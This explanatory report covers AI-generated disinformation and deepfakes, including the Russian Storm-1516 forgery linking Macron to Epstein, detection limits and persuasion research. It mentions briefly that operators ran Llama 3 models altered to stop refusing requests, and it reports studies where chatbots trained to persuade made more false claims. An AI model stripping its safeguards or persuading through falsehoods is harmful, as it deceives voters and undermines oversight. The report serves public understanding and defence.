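# Morgane Tual's reporting on AI-generated disinformation, deepfakes and online manipulation

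## Who is Morgane Tual, and what have they reported about deepfakes and AI-generated images?

Morgane Tual is a journalist at the French daily newspaper *Le Monde* who covers disinformation and internet culture. That beat now includes generative AI, which is software trained on many examples to produce text, images, sound or video on request. Reporters in this field write about fabricated pictures and recordings, the people who make them, and the social platforms where they spread.

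It is not yet clear what Tual has written about deepfakes and AI-generated images. The research for this report found no article with Tual's byline, either in full or as a title in someone else's references. It also found no profile or interview that would confirm the description above or add a job title, a date or an opinion. Such articles may well exist, because the research did not reach any page of Le Monde's site or cover the paper's podcasts. Until someone checks them, it would be unfair to attribute any finding or prediction about AI to Tual, so the rest of this report does not.

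Two other sources refer to Le Monde's journalism on the subject without naming the journalist. Pearltrees' *Le « deep learning », une révolution dans l'intelligence artificielle*, a bookmark collection, links to an explainer on deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, that the paper's digital section, Pixels, published on 24 July 2015. Numéro's *Deepfake* (2020) is a magazine article about Ctrl Shift Face, the alias of a Slovak special-effects specialist who makes face-swap videos. It quotes a remark from Le Monde that a bad deepfake is easy to make but a convincing one is very hard, since it needs a powerful machine, time, patience and above all skill. The English version of the article credits these words to a "geek columnist" in Le Monde, probably a garbled description of the video maker speaking to the paper.

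### What the terms mean

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The word joins "deep learning" and "fake". According to Knowable Magazine, it comes from the alias of an anonymous Reddit user who started the trend in November 2017. The legal scholar Langlais-Fontaine (2020), in *Démêler le vrai du faux*, also dates the term to 2017 and says the first deepfakes appeared on pornographic video sites, where users put the faces of famous actresses onto other women's bodies.

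Writers define "deepfake" differently. *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (2026), by the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF), defines deepfakes as digital manipulations that impersonate real people. *Le deepfake et son métadiscours* (Lloveria, 2022) uses a broader scheme from the researcher Vincent Claveau, which includes matching a person's lips to someone else's speech, transferring an actor's expressions onto a target's face, and inventing faces that belong to nobody. An invented face is not a deepfake under RSF's definition, so "AI-generated image" is the safer term for it. That term covers any picture made by generative AI, whether or not it shows a real person or is meant to deceive.

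The difference matters when reading statistics or headlines. A well-known fake image from May 2023 showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The Chaire Raoul-Dandurand (2023), a research centre in Montreal, groups it with other *hypertrucages*, the Quebec French word for deepfakes. But although the image was AI-generated and used to mislead, it didn't fake a real person's words or place a real person in a false scene. Whether a count of deepfakes includes it therefore depends on who does the counting.

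Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Misinformation lacks that intent, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A harmless video can become misinformation as it circulates. In July 2019, Ctrl Shift Face published a scene from *The Shining* in which Jim Carrey's face replaced Jack Nicholson's, and disclosed the edit by showing both versions side by side with the words "special effects" across them. According to Numéro, an incomplete extract without those words then circulated on Facebook, where commenters praised Carrey's acting.

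That notice was a home-made forerunner of the AI label, which marks a post's content as made or altered with AI.

An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state or its contractors, to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. French officials use a narrower term, "foreign digital interference". *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations* quotes the definition, which requires the direct or indirect involvement of a foreign state or other foreign body. The claims must be plainly inaccurate or misleading, and able to harm the nation's fundamental interests. They must also be spread through an online service, deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. This excludes domestic campaigns and foreign ones that spread only true but carefully chosen facts, though either could be an influence operation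 in the ordinary sense. The definition does not require the use of AI. An influence operation can rely on human writers and old photographs, and most deepfakes are not part of one.

### How a face swap and an image generator work

To make a face-swap deepfake, the maker collects close-up footage of two people, say an actor and a celebrity, and splits it into thousands of still frames. In the most common design, one neural network (the encoder) learns to compress any frame of either face into a short list of numbers that captures pose, expression and lighting. Two other networks (the decoders) learn to rebuild faces from those numbers, one for the actor's face and one for the celebrity's. After training, the maker runs the actor's frames through the encoder and sends the resulting numbers to the celebrity's decoder. The decoder produces the celebrity's face with the actor's expression, and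 the software blends it into each frame of the actor's video. Langlais-Fontaine describes a step that many programs add, in which two algorithms compete. One produces candidate images and the other rates their quality, so that the less credible ones are eliminated. A human impressionist or voice-imitation software supplies the voice separately.

Langlais-Fontaine infers from that contest that a system trained against a detector will tend to produce fakes that fool detectors. This is true of the detector used in training, but another detector that checks for traces the first one ignored may still catch them. As fakes and detectors both improve, neither is guaranteed to stay ahead.

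A text-to-image generator can make a picture without footage or an actor. Its developers train it on a very large number of captioned pictures. In the usual method, called diffusion, they gradually add random noise to each picture until it is unrecognisable, and a neural network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. A second component turns the captions into numbers that guide the prediction. When a user enters a prompt, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of it in steps, bringing the image closer to the prompt each time. The result is usually a new picture rather than a collage of stored photographs, although a generator can reproduce an image that appeared many times in its training data. The program has no record of whether a scene ever took place, so it can show a building on fire when there was no fire.

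Making a convincing face swap took much more skill and effort than using an image generator. Numéro reported in 2020 that anyone with a good graphics card could download DeepFaceLab, a free program, and produce a mediocre face swap, but that a specialist needed about a week to make a video that fooled people. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Knowable Magazine that manipulated media have always existed, and that the danger lies in letting anyone create Hollywood-style effects without skill or effort and spread them worldwide on social networks. Numéro's account was probably more accurate for face swaps at the time, but Farid's description fit better once image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney let people make images by writing a sentence.

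The public adopted these tools quickly. *Intelligence artificielle générative et création de contenu informationnel* points out that generative AI existed before ChatGPT, but its use by the general public was new. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, compared with two and a half months for Instagram.

The Pentagon picture, which anyone with access to an image generator could have requested, went viral and had a small effect on markets. The Chaire Raoul-Dandurand records that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.3% while gold and US Treasury bonds rose.

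### How French-language newspapers explained deepfakes

Tual's own articles are missing, so the closest view of the journalism around them comes from Lloveria's study of the French-language press. Lloveria, who studies signs and images at the University of Limoges, compared 159 newspaper articles published between 2018 and 2021 that contained the word "deepfake" or "deep fake" with the pictures that Google returned for the same words. Lloveria began by asking how a newspaper can show a good deepfake if the eye can't detect it, and hypothesized that the press always has to add a caption, a mark on the image or an explanation to show that it is fake.

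Many of the articles did this by teaching readers to look for flaws. *Les Échos* told them that crude deepfakes could not imitate natural blinking and that the light on the face might not match the light on the body. *Le Figaro* recommended checking the eyes and mouth, and *Le Journal de Québec* recommended checking the ears, the hair and the profile when the head turns. *20 Minutes* went through a video of a golfer frame by frame and found a hand that turned slightly transparent and a nose visible behind the sunglasses.

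Lloveria calls such flawed fakes "cheapfakes", a word that more commonly means fakes made with ordinary editing and no AI. The advice to look for such flaws soon became outdated, because a missing blink is a defect in particular software that developers can fix. Worse, a reader who has learned the list may mistake a fake video without these flaws for a genuine one.

Lloveria's material also includes a court case in which a video that was probably real was called a fake. The French comedian Dieudonné, on trial for insult, said that the video in evidence was a deepfake. *Aujourd'hui en France* reported the counter-argument that it was genuine because the picture showed no stray pixels, blur or discolouration. Lloveria rightly objects that the absence of visible flaws cannot settle the matter, because a good deepfake would have none either.

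Other deepfakes in the corpus were deliberately obvious. At Christmas 2020 the British broadcaster Channel 4 aired a fake Queen Elizabeth II who warned viewers about disinformation and then danced on a desk. *Le Figaro* wrote cheerfully about Doublicat, an app that put users' faces into famous clips. In these cases the joke makes it clear that the clip is fake, at least when people share the whole clip.

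Claveau, whom Lloveria quotes, goes further, concluding that video is no longer proof and that the safest course is to check who sent it and whether they deserve trust. This is ordinary reporting practice, and it stays useful longer than a list of visual defects. *Deepfakes: Trick or Treat?*, by Kietzmann and colleagues, similarly advises organisations to keep original recordings so that they can deny a fake, expose fakes early, press for legal protection and rely on established trust. But checking a source takes time, and a viral clip keeps spreading in the meantime.

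### Politics in the headlines, pornography in the figures

The political deepfakes that made the news included a false Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump in April 2018 and a false Mark Zuckerberg boasting of controlling people's data in June 2019. Both were warnings or art projects, and their makers said so. Langlais-Fontaine reports figures from Deeptrace, a Dutch company that tracked deepfakes, which counted about 14,000 deepfake videos online in 2019, 84% more than the year before. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and 99% of the pornographic ones targeted women. Coverage that treated deepfakes mainly as a threat to elections therefore left out most of the victims. Langlais-Fontaine judged that political and commercial deepfakes were still uncommon in France at the time, but that sexual ones were already present there. Deeptrace's count is old and covers only the videos the company could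 find, but the imbalance is so large that better counting would hardly have reversed it.

Benjamin Griveaux, the governing party's candidate for mayor of Paris, withdrew on 14 February 2020 after intimate videos appeared online. Some politicians, including Marine Le Pen, first supposed that the videos were deepfakes, but they were real. Less than three years after the word "deepfake" appeared, people were already doubting real footage because they thought it might be faked.

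Langlais-Fontaine found that the French offence against "revenge porn", the publication of sexual images without the subject's consent, did not cover fabricated images, because it applied to words and images that someone had actually recorded and courts must read criminal law strictly. The best fit was Article 226-8 of the Criminal Code, which punished publishing a montage of a person's words or image without their consent, with up to a year in prison and a fine of €15,000. The offence did not apply if the montage was obvious or the publisher said that it was one, which amounts to an early labelling rule. Langlais-Fontaine doubted that "montage", a film-editing term, fully covered a face that an algorithm had transformed. Parliament removed that doubt in May 2024, when it extended the article to content generated by algorithms and created a separate offence for sexual deepfakes.

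Journalists have since become targets themselves. RSF identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries whose likenesses deepfake makers used between December 2023 and December 2025, and it believes the real number is much higher. The most common method is to use a familiar face in a scam, which works because the audience trusts the person on screen. This complicates Claveau's advice to go by the source, because the apparent source is forged.

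## How is AI-generated content used in politics, and does it sway elections?

Most political uses of generative AI are more mundane than deepfakes of candidates. Operators use it to write articles for fake news sites, voice videos and illustrate rumours, and they combine this material with forged documents, stolen names and paid accounts. Some of it has drawn millions of views. Nobody has shown that it changed an election result, though experiments with chatbots give more reason to worry than the fake videos do.

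### A forged article about Emmanuel Macron

In a well-documented French case, a website imitating the online daily France-Soir appeared on 1 February 2026 at an address ending in .net instead of .fr. The US Justice Department had just released nearly three million documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and on 4 February the site published an article falsely linking President Emmanuel Macron to him. In *France detects Russia-linked Epstein smear attempt against Macron*, Moutot and Le Liboux reported for the news agency AFP that the supposed proof was an email to Epstein from the modelling agent Jean-Luc Brunel. The released files contain no such email.

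The operators falsely attributed the article to Victor Cousin, a reporter at Le Parisien. According to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026), they had already set up 91 fake articles under his name, presumably so that anyone who looked him up would find a history of published work. A reader who noticed the web address, or wondered why a Le Parisien reporter was writing for France-Soir, could still have spotted the forgery.

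The story then spread to X through a video that imitated a news report and had a soundtrack dubbed by AI. The accompanying posts showed screenshots of forged documents. The first account to share the video regularly relayed the same group's content. Other accounts followed, and Viginum, the French agency that detects foreign digital interference, believes they were paid. A French official told The Economist that the group had moved from relying on bots to paying cooperative accounts per click.

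Viginum spotted the operation the day the article appeared. At 1.22 the next morning, NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false claims, messaged Cousin to warn of the stolen identity. The real France-Soir complained, and the fake site went down that day. The video was still available on X on 6 February, according to Irish and Lo Nostro (2026) in *Pro-Russia disinformation falsely links Macron to Epstein, French government source says*. X did not reply when they asked whether France had requested its removal.

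Estimates of the audience differ widely. Deschamps (2026), in *La désinformation assistée par IA ?*, gives about 1.1 million views, consistent with The Economist's figure of "over 1m". NewsGuard counted 20.4 million views across 38,000 posts on X. The smaller figure probably covers the forged report and its direct copies, while the larger one probably covers every post that repeated the claim. Some of those posts may have been debunking it.

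### Who was behind it

Viginum attributed the forgery to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation that appeared in 2023. Deschamps quotes Viginum's confidence as "very high". In the first press reports, AFP's government source named Storm-1516, while the source who spoke to Irish and Lo Nostro mentioned tactics like those of Storm-1516 and a first post from an account tied to it.

AFP's source also connected the fake site to CopyCop, a network of false news sites linked to John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive living in Russia. According to this account, Dougan maintains part of Storm-1516's technical infrastructure. But the security company Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one network, so whether figures for the two describe the same thing depends on who compiled them.

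It is harder to establish who gives the orders. The Economist, citing Viginum, says that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, runs the campaign. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) is more careful, noting that Microsoft sees Storm-1516 as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm". It also notes that the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 US election. The Washington Post reported that a suspected GRU officer had financed and coordinated the operation from the start. Viginum corroborated the links but could not confirm the officer's direct involvement. Several independent investigations therefore support the Russian connection, but fewer support the exact chain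 of command. Moscow rejects such accusations.

### What AI did, and what people did

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes how operators run sites like the false France-Soir. The company's analysts found at least 141 new sites posing as French news outlets, all registered between February and June 2025. The operators use a language model to rewrite articles from real newspapers, then publish the results in bulk. A site can look like a minor local paper for months before the operators use it to publish a forgery. They had used only six of 35 American sites in the same network for original false stories.

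The operators very likely run the model on their own servers. Recorded Future identified two candidates, both versions of Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3 altered to no longer refuse requests. This frees the network from the rules of American AI companies, but the alteration can make a model worse at following instructions. Some articles went online with the model's replies still in them, including a remark that it could not visit external websites. The problem has probably eased since, because much better models are now free to download.

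In the France-Soir case, AI supplied the video's voice and perhaps some of the text. People chose the timing, copied the site, stole Cousin's name and paid for the distribution. A competent forger could have done all of it without AI, though filling 141 websites would have cost far more.

Viginum analysed 77 operations by the Storm-1516 network up to March 2025. In May 2026 Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told a parliamentary committee that the network had carried out more than 200 actions against French interests in two years (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2026). The network targets Ukraine more than France. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that over 40% of the fabricated stories target Ukraine and another third concern elections in other countries.

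### Other campaigns, and people who only want money

Viginum found four foreign operations aimed at the French municipal elections of March 2026. Storm-1516 imitated the campaign site of Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris, to spread a false version of his programme. A second pro-Russian group, Matriochka, made fake news reports under the logos of several outlets, including Le Monde, Tual's own paper. A network that Viginum calls Hydras Danbau used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites to spread divisive content. The fourth operation, Rokh Solis, smeared the left-wing party La France Insoumise. Viginum traced it to an actor in Israel but could not identify a client.

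Dhiver told Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, that all four operations had fairly limited visibility and had not spread beyond their own networks of accounts and sites. Viginum concluded that they were unlikely to have distorted what citizens knew during the campaign. Viginum has some interest in that conclusion because it helped to protect the vote, but it also has an interest in making the threat look large, and it didn't do so here. Its judgement covers those four operations but not the forged France-Soir article.

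In a new round before the 2027 presidential election, pro-Russian operators targeted the prominent politicians Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal in August 2026. *Après un deepfake visant Raphaël Glucksmann, le parquet ouvre une enquête* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry into a doctored video about Glucksmann that carried the branding of the news outlet Blast.

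A video made without state backing drew a much larger audience. In December 2025, a young man in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated report of a coup in France, which passed 17 million views on Facebook and TikTok. Dhiver told the committee that the man was advertising his service making believable AI videos. Other foreign accounts publish inflammatory content about France because platforms share advertising revenue with popular creators. Viginum counts some of this as interference even when the motive is purely commercial.

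It can be hard to tell why someone posts AI-generated political content. In April 2024, before the European elections, TikTok accounts with names such as "Amandine Le Pen" showed young women who claimed to be nieces of the far-right leader Marine Le Pen. The women did not exist, and their AI-generated faces had been put onto other people's videos. The clips promoted the far right, but whoever made them may have only wanted followers.

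### Reach

View counts are a weak measure because platforms generally count a view each time a post or video appears on a screen. One person can produce several views, and bots and users abroad who will never vote in France are counted too. NewsGuard identified 20 false claims by Storm-1516 in France between January 2025 and February 2026, which The Economist reports drew 194 million views. That averages almost ten million views per claim, but a few claims probably account for much of the total. A Storm-1516 clip claiming that Bournazel would turn the Centre Pompidou into a migrant shelter flopped.

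RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) draws the same contrast for the August fakes, which the media covered widely but very few internet users saw directly. Recorded Future, however, calls CopyCop's impact "significant" because real users often engage with its stories and some of the stories have entered mainstream politics. Meduza gives the example of a Storm-1516 story that US Vice President JD Vance repeated. The two accounts are compatible, since a network can fail often and still succeed when a powerful person picks up a story. Before the 2024 French elections, Recorded Future (2024) judged the impact of another Russian network, Doppelgänger, "very likely negligible" because it behaved like spam.

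*AMMeBa*, published in 2024 by Dufour, Pathak, Samangouei and colleagues, most of them at Google, is the largest survey of how much misinformation involves AI. It used about 136,000 fact-checks, and human raters spent two years classifying the images in a large sample of the false claims. AI-generated images were almost absent until early 2023 and then rose sharply. When data collection ended in November 2023, older methods were still more common, especially real photographs with false captions. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so the figures partly reflect their choices. The data are also old, and image generators have improved enormously since they were collected. Dhiver said in May 2026 that most of the operations Viginum follows now use generative AI, often for emotional images and videos that are not deepfakes in the strict sense.

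In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in a database that Wired magazine compiled during that year's elections. They assessed whether the maker meant to deceive and what the same content would have cost without AI. Half of the cases, including some campaign material and satire, involved no deceptive intent. For the deceptive ones, hiring an editor or an actor would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. This is good evidence that AI was rarely necessary for making an individual fake. It is weaker evidence about operators who want thousands of fakes, and a journalists' database will miss those that nobody noticed.

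### Belief and votes

People believe deepfakes, but no more readily than other fake media. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2021), showed Americans an invented political scandal as a fake video, an audio recording or a written headline. Up to half of the participants found the video credible, and about as many found the audio and the headline credible. If that still holds, people could have believed the forged France-Soir article without its video, though the video may have helped it spread.

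Believing a scandal does not necessarily change how people vote, because supporters may forgive it and opponents have already decided. The strongest recent evidence of AI changing political opinions comes from conversations with chatbots. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main 2024 presidential candidates. A bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points, which is a large effect for a single conversation.

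*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes AI persuasive. The researchers tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped little, but training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, including more false ones.

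Neither experiment shows that AI changed the result of an election. The participants had agreed to a political argument with a machine, which few voters would do for a campaign, and in a real election the other side would respond. But people increasingly start such conversations themselves. Dhiver cited an estimate that 20% of the French regularly use chatbots to get information. Outsiders can flood the web with propaganda in the hope that models will absorb it, but this takes great effort, and Dhiver worries more about a chatbot's owner changing its settings. The example given was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

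### The sceptics and their critics

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier made the best-known case against alarm over AI-generated misinformation. They argue that a larger supply of false stories changes little, because anyone who wanted them could already find plenty, most people see few of them, and those who see many tend to be partisans who already agree with them. They also argue that more realistic fakes add little because crude ones are enough for a willing audience. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay add that predictions of an AI catastrophe in the 2024 elections largely did not come true.

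The argument is much more convincing when applied to fake images than to chatbots. A chatbot that answers a voter's question reaches people who never went looking for propaganda, and in the 2025 experiments, chatbots shifted the views of people who disagreed with them. The calm elections of 2024 are also limited evidence about 2027, because the tools have changed so much.

Another reply is that votes are the wrong thing to measure. Dhiver told Pédech that the pro-Russian groups mainly want people to talk about them, so that the public becomes less sure what is true, rather than to convince anyone. If so, an article exposing a fake nobody saw may give the operators what they wanted, but ignoring a story that is already spreading can also do harm. Cousin thought Viginum's quick announcement had helped, because the coverage then focused on the forgery's detection rather than its contents.

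Widespread doubt about what is real helps politicians with something to hide. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in which a politician dismissed a real scandal as misinformation. The denial won back support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers collected their data before AI could generate convincing video from a one-sentence prompt, so video evidence may be less effective against false denials today.

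### Labels and detectors

A platform has several ways to tell whether a picture is AI-generated. The person posting it may say so. The generator may have attached a signed record of its origin to the file, under a standard called Content Credentials, or embedded a faint pattern in the pixels that only software can detect. Without these, the platform can run a detector, a neural network trained on real and generated examples, to estimate whether the picture is AI-generated.

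All of these fail easily. An operator won't confess, a screenshot removes the attached record, and someone who runs a model on a private server doesn't have to add a watermark. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with its Content Credentials intact to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it did so in the description, where few viewers look.

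Deepfake detectors do worse on fakes that circulate online than on laboratory test sets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Chandra and colleagues, tested existing detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors scored roughly half as high as they had on older test sets. Commercial ones did better but did not match human forensic analysts. When most pictures are real, even a good detector can wrongly flag many of them. If 50 of every 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones will flag 45 fakes and about 48 real pictures.

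Wrong AI labels do harm. In 2024 Meta reworded its "Made with AI" label after photographers complained that it appeared on real pictures with minor edits. Correct labels can also mislead, because they describe how content was made, not whether it is true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, by about a third as much as labelling them "false" did.

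An AI label would have done little against the forged France-Soir article. At most, it could have identified the synthetic voice, which many truthful videos also use, but the deception came from the invented email and the stolen byline. For this reason, Viginum mostly ignores content and looks at who registered a site, which accounts post together and whether someone is paying them. It then reports the accounts to the platforms, which decide whether to remove them because the agency can't order a removal. Dhiver praised the platforms' cooperation during the municipal elections. X has been less consistent elsewhere. Meduza describes an account with more than 630,000 followers that had published almost 60 Storm-1516 fakes, more than any other account. X banned it after Bloomberg asked about it, then restored it a week later without comment.
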